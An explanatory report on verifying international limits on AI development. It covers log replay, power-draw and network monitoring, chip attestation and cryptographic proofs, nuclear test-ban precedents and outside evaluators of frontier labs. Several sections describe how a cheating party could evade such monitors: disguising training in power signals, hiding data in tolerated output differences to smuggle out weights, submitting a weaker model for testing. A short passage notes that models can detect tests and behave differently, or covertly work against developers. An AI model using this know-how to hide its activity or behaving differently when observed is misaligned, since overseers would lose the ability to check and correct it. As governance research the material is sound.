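The total amount of work barely matters, so 300 checks are as good for a billion segments as for a million. But a cheat who needs to falsify only a few segments is hard to catch this way. If ten segments in a million were false, 300 checks would miss all of them 99.7% of the time.

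The calculation assumes that the owner commits to the record before learning which segments the inspectors will choose, and that every check of a false segment detects it. If only half of such checks do, 300 checks catch the cheat 78% of the time instead of 95%. If hardware faults cause one genuine segment in a thousand to fail its check, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false accusation.

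Above all, the calculation assumes that the log is complete. If an owner runs a forbidden job and doesn't log it, inspectors won't find it however much of the log they sample. They need other evidence that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did, such as the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe or the sensors and network taps discussed below.

Checking can take very little computing power. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers an AI service that misreports 0.1% of its answers. Checking 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) would expose the misreporting with 96% probability. For a large model, the checks would occupy at least 30 ordinary server processors for a day, however many customers the service has.

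The trusted cluster is a bigger obstacle than the computing required. It must hold the developer's real weights and data, so a single leak would expose the secrets the scheme is meant to protect. The developer must trust the building, its guards and every machine inside, and the inspectors must trust those machines to give accurate results.

### When honest results differ

Repeating a calculation is a clear test only if an honest repeat gives the same answer, and with AI chips it often doesn't. This is because computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a common 16-bit format. Adding the first two and then the third gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which is rounded to −65,504 because the format can't represent it.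 Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

A model makes billions of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once. One small difference can change a word, and the model then bases every later word on different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with the deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

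Inspectors could allow for some difference. Language models normally generate each token partly at random, and Karvonen and colleagues make the provider and the verifier use the same random numbers. More than 98% of tokens then match. Where they differ, the method measures how far the provider's token was from the verifier's. With 300 tokens, it could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits each to save money. It was worse at detecting a slight change in the randomness of one model's output when honest providers used a mixture of chips, because the mixture widened the range of normal results.

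The provider does no extra computing under this method, but any tolerance lets a cheat hide some information in ordinary-looking answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates this capacity at about a tenth of a bit per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could use it to smuggle out a large model in under three days.

Cankaya shows that inspectors can often require repeated answers to match exactly. In tests on Nvidia chips with two widely used software packages, answers matched to the last bit as long as the chip type, weights, software versions, division of work among chips and number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. The provider only has to record these conditions, whereas an earlier approach that forced identical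 results reduced output by about 20%.

Cankaya also reproduced the work of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, including a full pass through a small model with four billion weights. Badash and colleagues did the same for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the calculation in training and use, and matched three generations of Nvidia chips in every test. So an inspector doesn't need the same chips as the developer, or even any AI chips.

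Training is harder to repeat exactly. It involves calculating how to change each weight, sometimes using the same unpredictable additions, and combining results from thousands of chips. Software can fix the order of these operations, and Cankaya notes that some frontier developers already prefer this because it makes training more stable, so an agreement could require it. In an earlier approach, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer logs which way it rounded borderline numbers so that an auditor with a different chip gets identical results. The largest model tested had 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) re-runs blocks of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and allows small differences in the calculated numbers but requires the recorded data to match their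 hashes exactly.

### Watching the power supply

Inspectors might discover unlogged work by measuring the electric current a chip draws. Unlike answering questions, training repeatedly stops to update the model's weights, which changes the current in a recognisable way.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

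Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after showing it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the weight updates directly raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need more chips or more time.

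A verifier using this method has to guess which disguises a cheat might try. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoids this by recording only permitted work and flagging anything different. Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training among ordinary requests on a single H200. The monitor found all of them, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

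That result is impressive for one chip running a small model, but false alarms would be a serious problem in a data centre. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. That approach is reasonable for a large training run but less so for small jobs.

The method also depends on a good reference recording. When Kimpson left a kind of permitted work out of the recording, the monitor usually raised the alarm almost constantly, so the mistake was obvious. But an operator who spoils the recording could stop the monitor from detecting training without causing any unusual alarms. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by occasionally running known training and checking whether the monitor responds.

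The probe is cheap and the inspectors can own it, so they don't need to trust the chip. But the chip's owner may worry about what else the probe picks up. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical measurements of chips to recover a model's structure and even its weights. The owner would therefore want the raw signal to stay inside the building and only an alarm to leave it.

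### Monitoring the network

During training, chips constantly exchange the results of their calculations. The network taps that Baker and colleagues propose would copy this traffic, but researchers still have to develop software to check whether it matches the declared job. The taps would capture a great deal of information, possibly including the model's weights, so both sides would have to vet them and keep the data secret during analysis.

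*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* places the tap at the boundary of the data centre instead. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves, and the inspectors receive only the hashes. They can later demand that the original data behind any hash be sent to a trusted cluster for checking, so the owner can't rewrite the record afterwards. The device also overwrites unused parts of each message and sends messages on a fixed schedule, which leaves less room for hidden signals.

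The device protects the record of what crossed the boundary but doesn't show what the chips did inside it, so a forbidden job could still run. The aim is to stop that job's results from getting out, which requires guards to make sure there is no second connection. Building the device should take a small team of engineers a few months, and the parts are fairly cheap. The owner has to store all the original traffic for as long as inspectors may ask for it. The device has not yet been tested as a whole. Its software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single data-centre link can carry 100 billion.

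A much cruder method needs no record of the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but limiting how much data they can exchange with everything else. The chips could still serve customers, because text answers contain little data. Training a large model across many groups would be impractical because the groups couldn't exchange updates quickly enough. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about the owner's work, and engineers could probably impose the limit with small changes to existing equipment. The limit would become less useful as developers find ways to train with less communication.

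### Attestation

Some chips can provide evidence of what software a machine has loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes every layer of software it loads, then signs a report of those hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), each party can check for itself that the signature is genuine, the report is new and the software is what they agreed to run. The program then runs in an enclave, a protected part of the machine that even the owner isn't supposed to be able to read.

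If the hardware is sound, attestation proves which software started on a particular chip. The confidential model tests described by Scher and Thiergart depend on this. Attestation doesn't show that the software is harmless or that other chips are idle. It reveals very little confidential information, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes enclaves as fast compared with cryptographic proofs.

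Attestation is the only one of these methods already on sale, but the available products cannot yet do what a treaty would need. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged it better suited to checking a single chip than a frontier training run, because the available systems did not yet protect many AI chips working together. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Nvidia documents attestation for its H100 and B200 chips, but that none of the four AI providers it examined offers it through their normal services.

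Everyone who relies on the signature has to trust the manufacturer. That may be fine between two American companies, but Chinese officials would be relying on an American company's secret keys, and they have already questioned Nvidia about possible hidden functions in its chips. The owner could also tamper with the chip. Shavit assumes that a state with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its protections, so he wants inspectors to examine chips for damage rather than rely on remote reports.

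### Hardware that one side suspects

A manufacturer or government could hide a back door in a chip at any stage from design to packaging. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey's conclusion that no single method of checking gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A software patch wouldn't help, because the back door is in the physical chip.

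One way round this is to do without a chip that both sides trust. In the boundary device, the inspectors' processor calculates the hashes and the owner's processor controls when they leave. Simple glass splitters give each side a copy of the light in the cable, so the owner can confirm that only hashes go out and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has changed them. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a secret number and they then combine the two, so neither can choose the result.

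Exact emulation also helps. If an inspector can reproduce an AI chip's results on an ordinary processor, each side can check them on a machine it chose itself. That machine must still be kept somewhere the developer's secrets can't leave, but the inspector doesn't have to trust a rival's chip to check the rival's results. Shavit also recommends security components with published designs, which outsiders can examine for flaws, though publication doesn't prove that the factory followed the designs.

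Hardware that enforces rules as well as recording events is the hardest for rivals to trust. Petrie and colleagues would attach a secure processor to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, or refuse to let the chip connect to too many others. A protective case would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. Such a device could prevent a forbidden run, whereas the other methods only detect one. It need not send the owner's data anywhere, because it can apply the rule locally and report only that it did so.

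The stronger versions Baker and colleagues describe would require redesigned hardware around the chip, and even a simple version would take a few years to develop and install. Both sides would have to trust the device's design and manufacture.

Governments would also have to trust whoever can change the device's rules. A device that can stop a forbidden training run can probably also stop a hospital's computers or an army's, and few governments would give a rival that power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. That makes abuse less likely, but it also lets a cheat delay enforcement if its own government is one of the parties.

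### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could remove the need for trusted chips and trusted buildings. The developer first publishes a commitment, which, like a hash, fixes the weights without showing them. It then runs the model and turns the calculation into a huge set of equations. The verifier, or a public source of randomness, picks random points at which to test the equations, and a developer who has changed even one step will almost certainly fail. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns only that the equations hold.

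The difficulty is the amount of extra work the proof requires. Xia and colleagues explain that it has to cover every intermediate number in the calculation and uses a kind of arithmetic for which AI chips were not designed. The last two rows of the table show two of the published systems they reviewed. The first is FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November with *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and the second is a system that Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable*.

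| What the proof covers | System and size of model | Proving time | Compared with the ordinary calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's answers | FlashProve, 400 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second | 70 to 95 times as much |
| A model's answers | Sable, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times as long |
| One step of fine-tuning | VeriLoRA, 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | About 1,000 times as long |
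| A finished model's score on test inputs | zkLLMPoT, 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | No comparable figure |

The figure for FlashProve's overhead comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. These are large improvements over 2024, when the best system needed more than 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Proving every answer a company gives would still take too much computation, but the company could prove a random sample.

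FlashProve hides the model's weights, but Sable hides them only partly. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so he recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public. Both systems prove computations by a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In one test, Sable's whole-number version gave the same most likely next token as the original 86% of the time. A company therefore has to serve its customers the whole-number version for the proof to cover the model they use.

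Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They could show, for example, that the model a company deployed is the one that passed an agreed test. Compliance with limits on training is much harder to prove. Suppose a developer proves 300 randomly chosen steps of a million-step run, and each proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. The proofs would add 30% to the run's computation, while repeating the same steps in a trusted cluster would add 0.03%. Even this comparison understates the difficulty of proving training, because VeriLoRA handles only a light form of fine-tuning in which most of the weights stay fixed.

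*zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies only the finished model instead of proving each training step. It proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the length of the training run. But because it skips the training steps, it can't show how much compute or what data the developer used, which most proposed limits would restrict.

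The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but doesn't have to trust a manufacturer or guard. Solberg reports that a computer has checked the reasoning behind FlashProve's protocol, but that FlashProve's programs have only been tested. A proof covers only the calculation that the developer chose to prove, so, like a replay, it can't reveal a job that the developer left out of the log.

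### How inspectors could confirm a warhead

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. The radiation from a warhead can show that it is genuine, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how it is built. New START avoided the problem by counting covered objects on missiles without confirming that they were real warheads. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need to confirm that the warheads were real, or a state could hand over fakes and keep its weapons.

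One answer, from nuclear arms control, is an information barrier, a closed device that measures a warhead's radiation, compares it with agreed limits and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. The warhead's owner needs to be sure that the device doesn't store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector needs to be sure that it doesn't show green whatever it measures.

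Building several identical devices helps with both worries. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes some of the others away to dismantle. The device that measured the warhead stays behind, so it can't carry secrets out. As with work segments, if 1% of a large batch were faulty, dismantling 300 would probably reveal it. Inspectors checking AI computers could use the same method for network taps and power sensors. It would work less well for AI chips, which are expensive and so complicated that dismantling one might not reveal a fault.

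In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof for inspecting nuclear warheads. The owner secretly preloads a set of detectors with the negative of the image a genuine warhead would produce. Neutrons then pass through the inspected object and add its real image. If the object is genuine, the two images cancel out and every detector shows the same count, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspector decides at random which preloaded detectors to use on a known warhead and which on the inspected object, so an owner who prepared them for a fake would risk exposure. Researchers later tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes.

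Shavit's trusted cluster is in effect an information barrier for computations, and it raises the same two worries. Comparison with a known warhead, like Kimpson's power monitor, fails if the reference is false. Nuclear inspectors could reduce that risk by taking their reference warhead from a missile on active duty, where a state is unlikely to keep a dummy. A data centre has no obvious equivalent, because its owner can change what the chips run from day to day.

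AI inspectors have some advantages over warhead inspectors. They can practise on public models without endangering secrets, and they can repeat a computation as often as they like. But a warhead and the question inspectors ask about it stay the same between inspections, while AI developers constantly change their code. The inspection rules would have to change too. Each new test would reveal more about a secret model, and enough results together could expose something its owner meant to hide. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many tests to allow as well as which ones.

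## Whether limits on computing power capture what matters

A developer whose declared computers pass every check may still gain the capability that a compute limit is meant to prevent. Governments would limit training compute because inspectors can count operations and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But compute predicts capability only loosely, and the relationship changes every year as researchers learn to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

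### How fast a threshold loses force

Suppose researchers find a better way to filter training data, so that a model needs 10^24 operations to reach a level of capability that used to take 10^25. An unchanged cap on operations is then effectively ten times more permissive. Such efficiency gains are usually called algorithmic progress, although much of the improvement may come from better data.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls about three- or fourfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60×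 per Year* puts the halving time at two months.

MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and leave those below 10^22 unmonitored. The largest runs of 2025 used about 10^26. The table shows how long it would be, at each rate, until a developer could match the models of 2025 within those limits.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 10^24 operations are enough | Until 10^22 are enough |
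|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

At Ho's rate, after four years someone could match the best models of 2025 by running 16 H100s for a week, and a cluster that small would not have to be registered under the draft treaty. To keep the original margin, governments would have to lower every threshold tenfold each year and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects compute-based rules to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip can train a dangerous model. He thinks governments wanting restraint for more than a few months would also have to restrict some AI research, as the draft treaty does.

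Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls are uncertain. Researchers usually pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the training compute used to reach it declines from model to model. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so an estimate may rest on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of this method could produce an estimated improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Ho also reports an objection to one of his own papers, which assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the true rate might be up to nine times slower. A simpler comparison gives a modest rate of two- to fivefold a year, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

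It's also unclear whether progress would continue at these rates under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. If many improvements save more compute in larger runs, some of the measured progress came from runs getting larger. A cap would stop that part of the progress, and so would lose its effect more slowly. But the largest experiments used 10^18 operations, and the conclusions about frontier models extrapolate far beyond that. Ho points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, and a cap would do little to stop that.

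Most of these figures also describe catching up to an existing capability. A developer attempting something new has no stronger model to copy, so the compute it needs may fall more slowly. That makes a compute threshold somewhat better at delaying the first dangerous model than at preventing other developers from matching it later.

### Other ways past a training limit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and software adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more post-training into a smaller model. A rule that ranked models by training compute would have treated GPT-5, the newer and more capable model, as the lesser concern. Governments could count every operation spent on reinforcement learning, including the model's failed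 attempts. But much of that work consists of generating answers, so it can look like serving customers. A developer might generate solved problems, report the work as commercial, and train on the best of them months later.

Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each question. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs roughly 200 billion operations per token. If it uses a million tokens on a hard problem instead of a thousand, it does a thousand times as much computing, but the total is one five-millionth of the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations, and none of it counts as training. Barnett notes that dangerous uses may need so much computing that they are practical only in large data centres, which inspectors would be watching anyway. Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are being used to answer, as well as whether they are being used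 for training.

Spreading a training run across many sites doesn't change the number of operations, so a cap still applies to the total, but somebody has to add up the operations at every site. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, but 100 such clusters could do it in about a week if they lost no efficiency by working apart. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state training in secret while an agreement is in force would spread the work widely, and they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic between them, though he concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

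Distillation also makes compute accounts misleading, because most of the compute behind a "student" model went into training its "teacher" and appears in somebody else's records. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A developer could report a run like this honestly, stay far below a cap, and still have a model nearly as capable as one trained far above it.

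American developers such as OpenAI have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. It is hard to establish how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Ho's survey suggests that models can improve quickly without it, since some studies that tried to leave out distilled models still found very fast progress. But those studies weren't about Chinese companies in particular, and outsiders who don't know what data a company used can't tell whether its progress came from distillation or good engineering.

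The distinction matters for an agreement because distillation mostly helps a follower catch up. If a cap stops anyone from training a stronger teacher model, student models should level off near the best existing model. If one country restrains itself and the other doesn't, the cautious country's published models may even help its rival get ahead.

Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights can use the model without training it. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that deleted its copy could not prove to a rival that no others exist. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control even the small clusters that could run it. Barnett argues that preventing the training would be far less burdensome,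 which is the best reason to keep a compute cap despite its gaps.

### Testing the model instead

An evaluator can test what a model can do without knowing whether the ability came from a huge training run, clever data or distillation from another model. Amodei would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks this agreement would be harder to reach than a ban on AI-made biological weapons but easier than a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement.

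A developer could cheat by submitting a weak model for the test and using a stronger one afterwards. Scher and Thiergart would prevent this with the protected enclaves and signed reports that some chips already support. During the test, the enclave calculates a hash of the weights and code. Later, the evaluator picks some of the developer's servers at random and, without notice, requests a signed report of what they are running. If the hashes differ, the model has changed. The hash must also cover the surrounding software, because the same weights can do much more with better tools or a larger allowance of tokens. Every update produces a new hash, so the two sides would have to agree which updates need a new test.

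This works only on servers the evaluator knows about, and only if the owner can't extract the keys that sign the reports. A developer could serve the approved model to every customer and keep a stronger one for its own researchers.

The tests are also unreliable. A test can show that a model is able to design a dangerous virus, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because the evaluator may not have found the right instructions. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. MIRI judged in 2026 that capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, though an agreed slowdown might let the evaluators catch up.

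Tests of a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and by the time anyone tests the finished model, its weights exist and someone can copy them. Although tests can keep a dangerous model from customers, a limit on training can, at least sometimes, prevent the model from being built.

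### What outsiders have been able to confirm

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had several chances to check a company that wanted to cooperate. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a rise in the risk.

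The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Even so, the internal version changed their view, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing.

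An earlier review reached a similar result. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its February models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were crude. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, but on the basis of later evidence from other sources. In both reviews, the outsiders agreed with the company's conclusion but could not rely on the argument it gave, and a rival government would have less reason to agree under those conditions.

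The obvious remedy is to give outside evaluators better access. Anthropic promised in September to give them access similar to an employee's, and ABC News reports that Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. In a White House accord, companies also made a looser pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this access. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators and said Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The six-person METR team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access, with no veto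 over publishing risk analysis"). But it can require the team to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot with four organisations.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
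| METR (two planned assessments) | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring |
| Transluce (six weeks) | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The access is narrower than Altman promised. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the pilot doesn't meet the commitment. Each group gets what its assessment needs. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes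 it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the organisation's right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential to the pilot. That right is valuable because it at least lets readers see where the evidence stops. Apollo's earlier *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Inspectors checking an agreement would work in a similar way, but the pilot's four assessments cover how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, not whether OpenAI is slowing down.

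### Verifying a speed limit

AI systems that do AI research are the hardest case for any of these methods. A finished model can write code, plan experiments and analyse the results without starting a large training run, and power sensor readings from its chips would be much the same as when it serves customers. The research can then reduce the compute that the next model needs.

A compute cap might still slow this process if new ideas need large experiments. Economists of AI estimate a number that measures how much software improves as research effort grows. If it is above 1, AI researchers could speed up their own progress without extra hardware, but if it is below 1, the process would die out. Ho reports estimates on both sides of 1. The estimates also leave out the possibility that many improvements help only in large training runs. If so, even a very large number of AI researchers would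 soon need training runs that inspectors could count.

A speed limit of the kind Amodei proposed in September would apply to the research directly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's description of its 14-day wait, which covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly little. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capability, and six such waits would add up to 12 weeks.

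To verify even this rule, an inspector would need the company's access records and a list of every model it has trained, including those it never releases. The inspector would also have to know what each piece of work was for. An engineer who asks a model to make a program run faster may be improving a product or the software that trains the next model. Anthropic's wording lets safety research start at once, but work on making a model follow instructions better often also makes it more useful for research.

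Limiting the pace of progress itself would require measuring it. Inspectors could track, month by month, how much compute a company needs to reach a fixed level of ability. The published estimates that Ho collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, which is too wide to show whether a developer had kept to an agreed limit of tenfold a year. People inside the company could measure this better, because they would know the true training compute and could rerun an old method beside a new one. They could also examine the programming work. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. This suggests that AI is speeding up programming, but it is little evidence of how much faster the resulting models improve.

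The closest thing to a real trial is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive private data to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, because the evidence that shows how quickly a company is improving its methods also shows rivals how to improve theirs.

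Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain how to interpret it as a whole. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But it called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. So nearly four months later, a skilled evaluator with deep access and a willing company could not settle whether the models had crossed that threshold.

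A cruder rule would be easier to check. Barnett suggests inspectors could confirm that chips run only approved models, instead of trying to recognise forbidden research. A company could then keep a new model off its chips during the waiting period, except for agreed safety tests, and nobody would have to judge the purpose of an engineer's request. The company would lose two weeks of revenue from each model, or two to three months under the waiting period Amodei wants in law.

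## How much certainty is enough, and how soon

Early in 1963 the Soviet Union was willing to accept three foreign inspections a year as part of a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each government had based its number on how much doubt it could tolerate, and Daley points out that neither number came from scientists.

Instruments outside a country could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere or the sea, but underground tests were harder to identify because they shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that experts from both sides concluded in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The experts disagreed about how well the posts could tell such tests from earthquakes. In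 March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the US government thought smaller explosions could be hidden altogether.

If a tremor remained unexplained, someone had to inspect the site. American officials at first wanted 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. The table shows the chance that inspectors would visit the site of a secret test if they picked at random from 100 tremors.

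| Inspections a year | If there was one secret test | If there were ten (at least one visited) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Inspectors with other intelligence would have chosen what to inspect better than the table assumes, and seismology was improving. But the table can't establish that seven inspections would have been safe and three unsafe. That depends on how many secret tests the Soviet Union would have needed to gain anything useful, and on how much it feared being caught.

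American officials were flexible about the number of inspections. The Kennedy administration had thought eight to ten would be enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy himself would have considered five or six. In April 1963 Western ambassadors reportedly offered Moscow about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). Khrushchev would not accept more than three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

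Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, accepted that the Soviets might cheat on a test ban, but he thought the United States would be in more danger if every country remained free to test. Comparing a treaty with no treaty is more useful than comparing it with perfect compliance, which nobody was offering. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing to keep American weapons superior, so more inspections would probably not have won them over.

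The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. Both superpowers then routinely tested underground.

### How underground tests came under limits

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Explosions near that limit are easy to detect, but their size is hard to measure from a distance because some kinds of rock carry the shock better than others. Disagreement over how to measure it delayed ratification for years. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats settle it. The following year each side measured a test at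 the other's site.

The treaty took effect in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed. Its rules combined seismic monitoring with instruments in the ground near an explosion to measure the shock wave. A comprehensive ban followed in 1996, with a worldwide monitoring system and provision for on-site inspections, but it has never entered into force. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, nine states have signed but not ratified it, and another nine have not signed.

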